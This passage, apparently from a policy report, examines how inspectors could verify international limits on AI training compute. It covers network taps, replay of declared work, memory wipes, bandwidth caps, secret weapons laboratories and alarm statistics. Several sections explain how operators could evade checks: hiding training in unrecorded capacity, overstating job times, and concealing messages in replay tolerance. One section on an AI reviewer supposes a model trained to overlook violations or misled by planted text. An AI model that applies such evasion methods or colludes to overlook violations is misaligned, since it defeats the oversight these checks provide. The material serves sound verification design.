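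Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that inspectors can add taps to existing data centers. If the data center serves a chatbot, each tapped group could contain a few hundred accelerators, because the large data exchanges between parts of a model would stay inside the group. With 250 accelerators per group, the hall would have 40 groups. Training needs a larger group, perhaps the whole cluster, or taps on the much faster internal links.

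Hashing at these speeds is difficult but possible. Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, tested a 32-core server on a 400-gigabit-per-second link for its technical note *Network Traffic Hashing*. The server kept up when packets held 1,500 bytes or more, but not when they held 512 or fewer. The hashes also have to be long enough that two different packets are unlikely to share one. At the link's maximum of 595 million packets a second, a chance match would occur after about nine seconds with 64-bit hashes, but only after more than a thousand years with 128-bit hashes. The firm expects this approach to need roughly one server per link, and newer links are two to four times as fast as the one it tested.

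### How many records to check

If a share f of the records is false and the inspector checks k of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of the records are false, an inspector who checks 300 of them has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only 0.1% are false, 300 checks give just a 26% chance, and the inspector needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of records. Re-running 300 of the hall's 100 million daily exchanges takes 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, which one eight-accelerator server can do in less than a minute at 40% of peak speed. Generating the answers again one token at a time would be slower but would still take little compute.

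Random checks are likely to expose a large run hidden behind false records. The declared exchanges take 4 × 10²² operations a day. To reach 10²⁴ operations in a month using only that computation, the operator would have to falsify about 83% of the records, and two random checks would find a false one 97% of the time. But the declared exchanges account for only 7% of what the chatbot accelerators could do at full speed, so an operator could hide much more computation in the capacity that the records don't cover.

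### Work that leaves no record

An inspector could re-run every declared exchange, get the right answer each time, and still miss a training run on the same accelerators. Replay shows that the declared work is correct, but to rule out undeclared work, the inspector also needs an account of the accelerators' remaining time and memory.

Replay can also expose overstated running times, because it shows how long a job should take. Suppose the operator declares that each weather forecast takes four hours on 3,000 accelerators, but a re-run shows that one hour is enough. The other three hours could hold about 1.3 × 10²² operations of training. At four forecasts a day, that adds up to 10²⁴ operations in about 20 days. The calculation is harder for a chatbot, because its accelerators spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so the inspector has to account for memory traffic as well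 as arithmetic.

Taps limit what the operator can export. If replay must account for all outgoing traffic, the operator can't openly send out 200 gigabytes of new weights. But the weights could stay inside for a while, and one isolated group of 250 accelerators could perform 10²⁴ operations in under four months.

Wiping the memory would destroy such a run's progress. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a method in which the machine fills its memory with numbers calculated from a starting value from the inspector. The inspector then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them. The operator must fill every device at once, or data could move from one device to another during the check.

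The engineers estimate from smaller tests that wiping one compute tray of NVIDIA's GB200 system would take 43 minutes without its disks and more than 24 hours with them. Their test disk could write 4,000 megabytes a second at first but averaged about 160 over a full terabyte. Moving disks outside the monitored group would avoid most of this delay, provided the inspector controlled what the accelerators loaded afterward.

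If the 43-minute figure held for the hall, a daily wipe would take up 3% of its time. Together, the 10,000 accelerators could perform about 3.4 × 10²³ operations in a day, which is below the draft agreement's main limit but above its 10²³ limit for further training of existing models. Staying below the lower limit would require a wipe every seven hours, which would take up about 10% of the hall's time. Both figures hold only if no training progress survives the wipe or leaves the building.

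### When the same calculation gives different answers

Replay is complicated because a computer does not always give the same answer. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01.

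*LLM-42* (2026) explains that the number of conversations a chatbot's software processes together can change how the accelerator divides up its sums. The tiny difference that results may change a word. In one case in *BlockLock* (2026), a candidate token's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step, which put another token ahead and changed the rest of the answer.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) introduces a check that tolerates these differences. A language model normally chooses tokens partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. An inspector who has the seed can reproduce those numbers in the re-run. The inspector adds them to the model's scores, finds the token with the highest total, and measures how far the operator's token falls below it. The gap is zero when the tokens match, which happened more than 98% of the time. Averaging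 the gaps over 300 tokens almost perfectly separated correct answers from those of a model with its weights compressed to four bits.

The inspector can feed the prompt and recorded answer into the model together, which often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generating the answer again. The test is weaker when the operator may use several types of GPU, because the results of honest runs then differ more. With one model, this made a small change in the randomness setting hard to detect.

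Tolerance also lets an operator hide messages in the output. If the operator could choose freely among three tokens at 2% of positions, the chatbot's 50 billion daily tokens could carry about 200 megabytes of hidden data a day. Sending a 200-gigabyte gradient this way would take almost three years, though a compressed update could take less time.

Exact replay would close that gap. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that ordinary serving software usually gives identical results if the GPU type, software versions, number format and division of the model among GPUs stay the same. Only the number of conversations in each batch changes from moment to moment, so the operator needs to record that one extra number for each forward pass. Cankaya also wrote software that reproduces the GPU's rounding on a conventional processor, and checked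 it on a full forward pass of a 4-billion-parameter model, so an inspector might not need the same type of GPU as the operator.

Other work supports this. *Hawkeye* (2026) reports exactly reproducing 100,000 small GPU matrix multiplications on a conventional processor. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports matching NVIDIA's matrix library on all but 60 of 110,813 problem sizes, and traces those 60 to a bug in the library. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) instead replaces the code for one kind of model layer so that it gives identical results on three generations of GPU.

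However, Cankaya found some routines for compressed models that add numbers in an unpredictable order. In the *BlockLock* experiments, an H100 gave varying answers even when handling one conversation at a time, until the researchers switched off one of NVIDIA's routines. An agreement would probably have to exclude such routines.

Operators can also use software whose results don't depend on batch size, but estimates of how much this reduces throughput differ widely. For the best-known version, from the company Thinking Machines Lab, Cankaya gives a loss of about 20%, while *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives 61.5% for a baseline implementation. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its own version.

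### Re-running training

Shavit's 2023 proposal applied replay to training. Each accelerator would occasionally log a hash of the weights held in its memory. Inspectors would later read the hashes from a random sample of accelerators, and the developer would have to explain each hash with a record of the training data, code and intermediate weight snapshots. If 1,000 of the hall's 10,000 accelerators had taken part in a hidden run, a sample of 29 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. The scheme needs a log that the operator can't switch off or alter, which current accelerators lack.

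A proof of training data is a record that convinces an inspector that particular data produced particular weights. The inspector can start from one snapshot, repeat the training steps and check whether they produce the next snapshot. Early versions accepted small numerical differences, which let a cheater build up a larger change gradually. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) therefore requires an exact match.

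One test repeated steps of fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to a model. Each training snapshot has to include the weights, the optimizer's running averages, the random-number state and the position in the data, because a missing piece could change the next step. Across models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 repeated steps matched exactly. Making the training repeatable slowed it by 13–50% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

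In a complete trial with 100 training steps, the checker picked ten at random and caught a falsified record at the eighth. Checking took 145 seconds and the training itself took 363, so at this scale the check took about 40% as long as the training. Choosing steps whose records looked unusual cut checking time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but raised it by 38% when the provider cheated by skipping updates. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that a successful audit doesn't show how much computation the provider performed in total.

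*OPEN-1B* (2026) extends exact replay to the initial training of a language model with about a billion parameters. Its developers published the data, a hash for every step and a snapshot every 100 steps, so anyone can re-run any step on ordinary hardware. Exact replay required matrix arithmetic several times slower than usual.

Storage and checking time become serious problems at frontier scale. The 10-trillion-token run in the earlier example has about a million updates. Saving a 1.6-terabyte snapshot every 100 updates would take 16 petabytes, and repeating one 100-update stretch would take 100 H100s about four hours. The inspector would also have to reproduce the order in which thousands of accelerators combined their gradients. No one appears to have published a test of this on a frontier run. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is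 possible*, say that rules based on training computation still depend on developers' own reports because there is no technical way to verify the total.

### Re-running a weather forecast

Weather codes have an advantage here because they normally save their full state at intervals so a run can continue after a crash. Developers commonly test whether a restarted run exactly matches an uninterrupted one, and many codes pass on the same machine with the same settings. A different compiler, processor or division of the grid can change the rounding. Adding up a quantity over the whole globe can cause this because the order of the additions may change, but swapping boundary data doesn't cause it by itself.

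To check one simulated hour of the hall's ten-day forecast, the inspector would need the 40-gigabyte state at the start of that hour, the program, its settings and any random seeds. The inspector would run 60 one-minute steps and compare the hash of the final state with the hash the operator had committed to. If the full forecast takes an hour to run on 3,000 accelerators, this segment takes 15 seconds on the same machine, or about 12 minutes on 60 accelerators at the same efficiency.

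If an exact match isn't possible, the inspector could run the segment several times with tiny changes to the starting state and check whether the operator's result falls within the spread of those runs. Short segments suit this test because small differences in a forecast have little time to grow. Nobody appears to have tried the test against an operator who is hiding AI training. The operator could also still train a model between genuine forecasts.

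### Prototypes and open questions

Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with the DiFR check on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. Neither project appears to have published a detection rate for hidden training yet. Cankaya's target is for monitoring equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

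Zero-knowledge proofs, which let an operator prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the model, could replace replay in some cases. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer one token at a time would take more than 18 days, but proving 300 randomly chosen tokens would take only about 67 hours of machine time. Participants in the public exchange over Plan A's design disagreed about whether this sampling works, because proving one token may also require proving the calculations for all the preceding text.

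The computing time needed for such proofs is falling but remains high. In a test in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), one inference took 13.9 hours, almost all of it running the model in the whole-number arithmetic that the proof requires. Committing to the record and proving 5 of its 163 parts took 21 minutes, and checking the proof took 46 seconds.

The discussion of Plan A also raised the problem of deciding whether a replayed program is training. A list of approved programs and models is enough for a chatbot, but an inspector who allows new code has to work out what it does. One suggestion is to limit the size of each job instead. A typical exchange in the hall involves about 9 kilobytes of text, while a training step for a model of the same size starts from 1.6 terabytes of saved state. A limit between the two could exclude ordinary training without anyone reading the code.

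Critics also doubted that operators could keep every program exactly repeatable through years of updates, particularly for training. If harmless mismatches were frequent, a cheater could pass off mismatches caused by cheating as harmless too. Cankaya acknowledges this problem and wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, but does not specify the procedure.

Training across several data centers is also hard to check, because the inspector would have to match very large flows of data at both ends. A replay computer that the inspector trusts has to read the operator's code and users' conversations. A company might accept the risk of a leak if the computer can send out almost nothing, but a weapons laboratory is much less likely to.

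## Inspecting computers whose work is secret

Suppose the hall's 3,000 weather accelerators belong to a nuclear weapons laboratory instead. The operator declares that they simulate the country's aging warheads but gives no details, because the code, inputs and results are secret. At 40% of peak speed, these accelerators could perform 10²⁴ operations in about ten days. The inspector can't replay their work to check whether they have done so, and may not be allowed to record their power use either.

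### What the laboratory is protecting

Countries that no longer test nuclear weapons rely on simulation to judge whether their warheads still work. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs* describes two purposes of such checks, which are to confirm that a weapon will explode with its intended force (reliability) and that it won't explode by accident (safety).

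Some nuclear programs need large computers much more than others. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), by the auditors of the United States Congress, summarizes an Energy Department study that concluded better computers would help China's program most, especially if a treaty banned all nuclear testing, while a new nuclear state could design its simple first weapons on personal computers. A country with a modern arsenal therefore has a believable reason to run a very large computer in secret, so stockpile work is also good cover for other computing, such as AI training.

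To replay a stockpile simulation, an inspector would need the code and its starting state, which includes the shape and materials of a warhead. Showing these to an international team might break the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids nuclear-weapon states from helping others acquire such weapons. A recording of the computer's power use contains much less, but it could still show how long each phase of a calculation lasts. Even the dates of the runs might be sensitive, since a sudden rise in computing could mean the laboratory had found a fault in a warhead.

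Companies also have secrets, including model weights, training methods and customers' conversations, but these are usually easier to accommodate. Scher and Thiergart point out that if AI advances quickly, what inspectors learn about a company's methods may be obsolete within months or a couple of years. Inspectors could live on site until then. This wouldn't work for the laboratory, because a warhead design can stay in service for decades.

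### Safeguards on exported supercomputers

The United States faced a similar problem when it sold supercomputers abroad, because a machine that forecasts the weather can also help design weapons. In the mid-1980s India wanted one to predict the monsoon. American negotiators asked that Americans operate the machine and be allowed to make surprise inspections, and India objected that this would infringe its sovereignty. By December 1986 the United States had reportedly dropped both demands (Christian Science Monitor, *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*).

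The Americans also limited the hardware. Under the 1987 agreement reported in the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*, India got a Cray with one processor instead of the two-processor model it had requested. A minister told the upper house of India's parliament (Rajya Sabha, 1987) that the processors were identical and only the capacity was lower. India's forecasting center, NCMRWF, dedicated the machine in March 1989. According to Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray*, it remained under direct American security until 1994, so the final terms seem to have been stricter than the 1986 report suggested.

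These safeguards apparently stopped some open attempts at military use. A 1993 article by Stuart Auerbach, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021), cites an Indian newspaper report that the center turned away scientists who wanted to make calculations for combat aircraft and missiles. Because those scientists had asked for permission, the episode isn't evidence that the guards would have noticed an authorized user secretly running the same calculations.

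Strict conditions also encouraged India to do without American machines. Washington argued for two years over safeguards for another Cray, and India gave up the purchase in December 1992. By then Indian engineers had built their own supercomputer, the Param, which India could use in its nuclear program without restrictions. Martin and Raghuram add that India's atomic research center and a defense research group built their own machines for strategic work.

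The closest precedent for the weapons laboratory is the proposed sale of a Cray supercomputer to Israel's Ministry of Defense for a secret site. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* reports that experts from five American agencies voted against the sale in October 1995 because nobody could verify how Israel would use the machine. The United States then raised the speed threshold for supercomputers above the Cray's speed, so officials approved the sale, although American inspectors still couldn't enter the site.

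Declarations about secret work have not always been true. Russia's atomic energy ministry first said that it wanted American supercomputers for environmental modeling. Its minister later admitted that the machines would help confirm the reliability of Russia's nuclear weapons. An operator hiding AI training in a data hall would do the reverse, falsely declaring it as nuclear stockpile work.

### Did anyone check how the machines were used?

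On paper, American officials could obtain broad rights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* sets out the standard conditions that applied to sensitive destinations in the 2000s. The buyer's security staff had to vet users, inspect programs and keep usage logs for at least two years. American officials could visit at short notice and analyze any program on the machine. CustomsMobile, which republishes American trade rules, still listed a safeguard plan requirement in August 2026.

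Licenses in the 1990s could include similar conditions, but the government hardly used them. Commerce Department officials told GAO in 1998 that they may have reviewed computer logs in the past but no longer did. They had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They considered the exporter responsible for overseeing the safeguards.

Officials visited some machines after delivery, mainly to confirm that they were where they should be. Experts at the Energy Department's laboratories said it was easy to conceal how a computer was being used, and that the visiting officials had not been trained to find out. Specialists could have done so by examining the computer's internal data, but this would have been costly and intrusive.

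Even checking locations proved difficult. A law passed in November 1997 required a visit to every fast computer sold to certain countries. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) found that officials had completed 104 of the 390 visits required for the first year's exports. Only 1 of the 191 visits required in China was completed, and China had refused earlier visits on grounds of sovereignty. All 104 results were favorable, meaning that an official had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with its license. Another check, then unfinished, found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user.

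So the visits could reveal that a computer had gone to the wrong owner, but this record gives little reason to think they would have exposed a forbidden job on a computer in the right place. The United States also had leverage because it could refuse a sale. A government inspecting a rival's existing machines lacks that leverage and would probably be asking for at least as much access as India and China resisted.

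### Lessons from chemical and nuclear inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention includes a procedure, called managed access, for inspecting places that hold unrelated secrets. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and limit chemical tests to checking whether particular substances are present. Inspectors may have to choose a random sample of buildings instead of entering them all. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern another way. These rules were written for the convention's challenge inspections, but no government requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so the procedure has little record in real disputes.

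The host may also log off its computers during a visit. A chemical inspector can still examine tanks and pipes, but in a data hall the evidence is on the same computers as the host's secrets. Managed access is therefore better suited to counting accelerators and tracing cables than to finding out what the accelerators are calculating.

Nuclear inspectors have a closer equivalent, the information barrier. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on ways to check containers of plutonium from weapons. Detailed radiation readings could reveal how a weapon was made, so a sealed computer would compare them with agreed thresholds, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and show only a green or red light. The inspector has to be sure that the host hasn't rigged the device, and the host has to be sure that it doesn't record or transmit secrets. But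 if either side takes the device away to examine it, that side could tamper with it. The project ended without leading to regular inspections.

### Limiting the number of accelerators

The least intrusive option is to exempt a secret site from checks on its work but cap its size. Inspectors would count the accelerators under managed access, with screens off and other equipment covered. The count may reveal little new, since El Capitan, a supercomputer at an American weapons laboratory, already appears in public rankings.

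The inspectors would learn nothing about what the accelerators do, so the cap has to be low enough to make a forbidden run impractically slow. The table assumes H100s that train continuously at 40% of peak speed.

| Accelerators at the site | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
| 80 | 1 year | 100 years |
| 128 | 7.5 months | 62 years |
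| 3,000 | 10 days | 2.7 years |
| 8,000 | 4 days | 1 year |

If an exempt site must be small enough that it would need a full year to exceed the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations, it could have only 80 H100s, which is far too few for a modern stockpile program. With a limit of 10²⁶, it could have 8,000. The agreement would also have to cap the total computing capacity of all exempt sites, because five sites with 8,000 H100s each could together complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about ten weeks. The cap should count operations per second instead of chips, since about 2,000 of NVIDIA's Rubin accelerators can do as much 16-bit arithmetic as 8,000 H100s.

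An agreement could instead require secret sites to use processors that are slow at the low-precision arithmetic of AI training. This also works only with the higher limit. A supercomputer that performs 2 × 10¹⁸ FP64 operations a second, slightly fewer than LineShine, could train a model using only FP64 arithmetic. At 40% of that speed, it would reach 10²⁴ operations in about two weeks but would need four years to reach 10²⁶.

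### Limiting the links between accelerators

Larger sites might be acceptable if their accelerators were split into the small pods described earlier, with only slow links between them. Scher and Thiergart suggest 128 accelerators per pod and a limit of 1 megabit a second in each direction between the pod and everything else. Inspectors would use visits and cameras to check the network equipment, and metal enclosures could block hidden radio links. Nobody would have to look at the code. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that this could be ready in under two years.

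The limit is based on Llama 3.1, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model. During training, each pod has to exchange a gradient of about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, which requires about 131 gigabytes a second of bandwidth. When the same model serves users, a pod can process about 40,000 input tokens a second, which requires at most 85 kilobytes a second. Ordinary training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as text inference.

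This gap is smaller for training methods that communicate less. Scher and Thiergart cite experiments in which groups of accelerators trained separately for up to 500 steps before exchanging updates, and another in which compression made gradients 117 times smaller. They assume a developer could combine a hundredfold saving from each approach, which would reduce the traffic to about 13 megabytes a second. Their limit would still make this kind of training about 100 times slower.

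Multiplying the two savings gives only a rough estimate, as Scher and Thiergart acknowledge. The compression result comes from fine-tuning, and the test with 500 separate steps used a model with only 150 million parameters. Scher and Thiergart also considered a developer who gives each pod some of the model's layers, so that pods exchange intermediate results instead of gradients. Even with a hundredfold saving, their example would process only 1,250 tokens a second, about 2,000 times slower than Llama's training.

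The same limit would cripple a large simulation. In the weather model described earlier, a pod covering 8 by 16 blocks would have about 1,920 columns of air along its edge and send about 15 megabytes of boundary data at every step. The table compares this with the other kinds of traffic, assuming the ten-day forecast normally takes an hour.

| Work on a pod of 128 accelerators | Traffic in each direction |
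|---|---|
| Ordinary training of the Llama model | 131 gigabytes a second |
| Weather forecast at full speed | 61 megabytes a second |
| Training with 10,000 times less communication | 13 megabytes a second |
| Proposed limit | 125 kilobytes a second |
| Text inference | 85 kilobytes a second |

Under the proposed limit, each one-minute step of the forecast would take about two minutes to compute, so a ten-day forecast would take about 20 days. A limit high enough for the forecast to run at full speed would still block ordinary training, but it would allow training that communicates less, so no single limit on traffic separates the forecast from all training.

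A stockpile simulation spread over several pods would have the same problem. It might be affected more than the forecast if it divides its grid in all three dimensions, because each block then has more neighbors. Simulations that fit in one pod would run normally, so a laboratory could still do studies made up of many separate small runs. The most detailed simulations, which are the main reason to buy such a large machine, would become impractical.

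The pods also need occasional fast access to load new data. Loading the Llama model at 1 megabit a second would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest opening a faster connection perhaps once every 48 hours. A pod could also use that connection to export weights unless the inspector kept the limit on outgoing data. At 6.2 seconds a step, the 48-hour gap would allow about 28,000 training steps, far more than the 500 in the experiments, but future methods might tolerate longer gaps.

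Pod size matters as much as the link. Even a completely isolated pod of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in seven and a half months. Under the draft agreement, pods would probably have to be closer to 16 accelerators, which would allow fewer simulations. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, a single pod would not be a concern.

### Recognizing the work without seeing it

An inspector who does not restrict the hardware has to learn something about the work. One way is to record a signature while the laboratory runs its code on harmless inputs, such as a published test problem. Unlike a chatbot, a physics code may behave differently when the inputs change, since it can refine its grid in some places, switch on other calculations or repeat a step until the answer settles. Real warhead simulations might then fail to match the signature, and the laboratory could explain the mismatch only by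 revealing the secret inputs.

The laboratory could reduce this problem by recording several test problems that exercise different parts of the code. But a broader reference might leave more room for hidden training, and choosing problems that resemble real warhead calculations could reveal something. The inspector would also see power readings from secret runs for as long as monitoring continued.

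An information barrier could keep those readings secret. A sealed device would compare them with the signature and report only whether they matched. If the device worked as designed and reported once a day, it would release at most 365 bits a year, too little to describe a warhead. Combining a whole day's evidence before each report would also reduce false alarms.

However, a plutonium detector measures a physical property with a known value, whereas a device that recognizes computations relies on statistics, and nobody appears to have tested one on stockpile codes. If the device reported a mismatch, the inspector could not look at the readings to see why. It could also fail while still reporting no problem, as Kimpson's detector did when its reference recordings were contaminated.

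Replay could use the same kind of barrier. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose installing monitoring hardware in ordinary data centers and using a separate data center, verified by both sides, to process sensitive records without revealing them. They assume that future treaties may have to cover very sensitive government work, and think this approach could work for data centers within a few years if governments make a serious effort. A weapons laboratory would still have to send warhead data to a building that a rival had helped to equip. It might prefer an isolated room on its own site, but then the inspector would have more reason to worry about tampering.

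### Letting an AI read the code

An AI reviewer could examine the laboratory's code, inputs and logs on an isolated computer and choose a verdict from a short list agreed by both sides. They would inspect the reviewer beforehand and erase its memory afterward. The reviewer could assess things a power detector can't, such as whether a neural network inside a simulation has a scientific purpose. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that AI systems able to do such work with secret data were one to four years away.

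This is the most intrusive option, because the reviewer sees everything. The laboratory has to trust that the computer can send out only the verdict and that the erasure works. The inspector has to trust that neither the reviewer's developer nor the laboratory has trained it to overlook violations. The laboratory also writes the files the reviewer reads, so it could include text meant to mislead the reviewer. Scher and Thiergart warn that the models would need to resist manipulation better, and that models capable enough for the job may not be trustworthy.

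Inspectors could test the reviewer by mixing files from known training runs with genuine simulation files. They would also need a way to handle disputes, since nobody can question the reviewer once it has been erased. If both sides kept hashes of the reviewer and the files it had read, they could reload the same ones and repeat the review. Even an honest and capable reviewer can assess only the files it is given, so the inspector still needs attestation or replay to show that the machine ran the reviewed code and nothing else.

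### Should secret sites be exempt?

The main argument for exempting weapons laboratories is political, since an agreement on frontier AI would need the United States and China, and neither is likely to let a rival study its warhead simulations. Opening the laboratories to inspectors could also spread knowledge of nuclear weapons. There are few such sites, and using their machines for AI training would take computing time away from work on the stockpile. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a strict cap on accelerators, an exemption might therefore leave only a modest gap in verification.

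The argument against exempting secret computers is that the governments running them are also the most able to break the agreement. They already have guards, staff with security clearances, electricity and a good excuse for refusing visitors. A government that wanted to cheat could move accelerators to a weapons laboratory or classify an existing data center. Israel's Cray supercomputer shows how easily a site can escape scrutiny when governments change a threshold, even if inspectors know no more about it than before.

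Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible. Scher and Thiergart make a similar suggestion and think governments could arrange such separation within one to two years. The hall's chatbot accelerators would move to another building with its own power supply and network, where inspectors could use the full range of checks. The exemption would then cover only the 3,000 stockpile accelerators.

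Separation would make it harder to pass off ordinary AI equipment as part of the stockpile program, but the remaining accelerators could still train a model. The 3,000 H100s would take 2.7 years to reach a limit of 10²⁶ operations, and the parties might accept that risk. The same chips would reach the draft's limit in ten days, so exempting a laboratory of this size would defeat the purpose of the rule. The parties would have to persuade the laboratory to accept a sealed device or an AI reviewer, or give up enforcing so low a limit there. No one appears to have tested either the device or the reviewer at such a site.

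## Weighing the evidence and acting on an alarm

Every check described so far can miss hidden training or raise an alarm over permitted work, so an inspector has to combine several before judging a site. For example, a site five times the size of the hall might have 50,000 accelerators that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak. The operator declares that 70% of the accelerators serve a chatbot, 20% forecast the weather and 10% are idle.

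How much the inspector can safely miss depends on the limit. Developers seldom publish the size of their largest runs. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 in 2025, and newer models may have taken more. The table gives times for a run the size of Grok 4's, for the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations, and for a looser limit of 10²⁶.

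| Share diverted | Accelerators | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,500 | 12 days | 1,157 days | 16 years |
| 10% | 5,000 | 6 days | 579 days | 8 years |
| 30% | 15,000 | 46 hours | 193 days | 2.6 years |
| 100% | 50,000 | 14 hours | 58 days | 289 days |

If no other site contributes to the run, the inspector has about three years to notice a 5% diversion and six months to notice a 30% one with a limit of 10²⁶. With the draft's limit, the inspector has less than two weeks to notice the 5% diversion and less than two days to notice the 30% one.

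### How many false alarms to expect

Kimpson's current probe raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one processor. At that rate, the whole site would raise about 5,700 an hour, or 136,000 a day. These averages hold whether or not the alarms are independent, but independent alarms would arrive steadily from all over the site. If the alarms share a cause, such as a software update, thousands may sound within a minute and then none for days.

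The true alarm rate could be very different, because the processor was idle for most of the 8.8 hours. The idle time alone implies about 600 alarms an hour from the site's 5,000 idle accelerators. Kimpson's data are compatible with anything from zero to 220,000 alarms an hour from the 35,000 chatbot accelerators, and there are no data for the weather accelerators.

Suppose the inspector's staff can investigate one false alarm a day. The detector could then average no more than one per 1.2 million accelerator-hours. To show with 95% confidence that it is that reliable, the inspector would need to test it on about 3.6 million accelerator-hours of honest work without a false alarm. The site accumulates that many in three days, but the inspector would have to know that nobody was training AI during that time.

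It makes more sense to count how many accelerators are in alarm at once. Kimpson's idle processor spent at most about 0.1% of its time in alarm, whereas training kept the alarm on almost continuously. If every accelerator behaved like the idle one, about 50 would be in alarm by chance at any moment, and rarely more than 80. Diverting 5% of the accelerators to training would add 2,500. A threshold of a few hundred would easily separate the two cases, provided the false alarms were independent. But a new version of the chatbot software could trigger false alarms on all 35,000 chatbot accelerators at once.

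Sampling also reduces the work. If the operator diverts 5% of the accelerators, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A sample of that size would produce about seven false alarms an hour. Sampling works only if the operator doesn't know which accelerators are in the sample.

The inspector can't save time by investigating only the highest scores. In Kimpson's recordings, hidden training, openly run training and non-AI work all scored between 0.66 and 0.71, so a higher score didn't mean that training was more likely.

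### What one alarm means

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms if cheating is rare. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is right:

P(cheating | alarm) = B × D / (B × D + (1 − B) × F)

Here B is the base rate (the chance of cheating before the alarm), D is the detection rate, and F is the false-alarm rate.

Suppose 100 out of 100,000 sites are secretly training AI, a base rate of 1 in 1,000. A test with a 96% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate flags 96 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest sites, so only 96 of the 1,095 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

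The table repeats the calculation for two tests that Kimpson and colleagues simulated, both using a building's power meter. One uses a single five-minute recording of undisguised training and has the error rates given above. The other combines a day of recordings of training under the strongest disguise, and has a detection rate of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

| Base rate | Chance of cheating after a five-minute alarm | Chance of cheating after a day-long alarm |
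|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 8% |

These error rates come from simulated sites that ran no weather forecasts. If forecasts set off the five-minute test at 20% of honest sites, an alarm would raise a 1% probability of hidden training to only about 5%.

Nobody can measure the base rate of cheating, and rival governments will disagree about it. After the same five-minute alarm, a government that had put it at 1 in 10 would be 91% sure of a violation, while one that had put it at 1 in 1,000 would think the alarm was probably false. Governments are more likely to agree in advance on what evidence justifies a visit than on the probability that the other side is cheating.

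If the base rate of hidden training is 1 in 100, a single day-long test without an alarm lowers the chance of it to about 0.13%. A week without an alarm hardly lowers it further, because the test would probably keep missing the same disguised runs.

### When a second check helps

Suppose 1 site in 1,000 hides training, and two checks each detect 90% of hidden training and wrongly flag 1% of honest sites. If one check raises an alarm, the chance that the site is hiding training is 8%. If both do and their errors are unrelated, the chance is 89%.

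If half of one check's false alarms come from a weather code whose rhythm also sets off the other check, two alarms mean only a 14% chance of cheating. If the checks were always wrong at the same time, the second would add no information and the chance would stay at 8%.

Separate checks can also fail for the same reason. A large battery can smooth out the power swings that training produces, so two meters on its grid side would both miss them. In their separate study of energy use, Kimpson and colleagues assume that the declared work really ran when they calculate how much hidden work a meter could overlook. False job records would therefore undermine the energy check too.

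An inspector gains most by pairing checks that fail for different reasons. A weather code with a one-second rhythm may set off both a building meter and a rack meter, but the rhythm doesn't affect whether the forecast's records match in a replay.

If the two checks err independently, acting when either raises an alarm would catch 99% of hidden training but flag 2% of honest sites. Acting only when both raise an alarm would catch 81% of hidden training and flag 0.01% of honest sites. The inspector could reasonably use the looser rule for asking the operator a question and the stricter one for demanding a visit.

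### Keeping accounts of computation

Job records are useful evidence only if they cover the whole site. Dean and Larsen propose that each AI company log all its computation in accelerator-hours. An entry for a research job would name its owner, code and data, and any AI agent that started it. An entry for customer use would give the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the company later trains on the text. It would also include the transcript, unless the company doesn't retain that customer's data.

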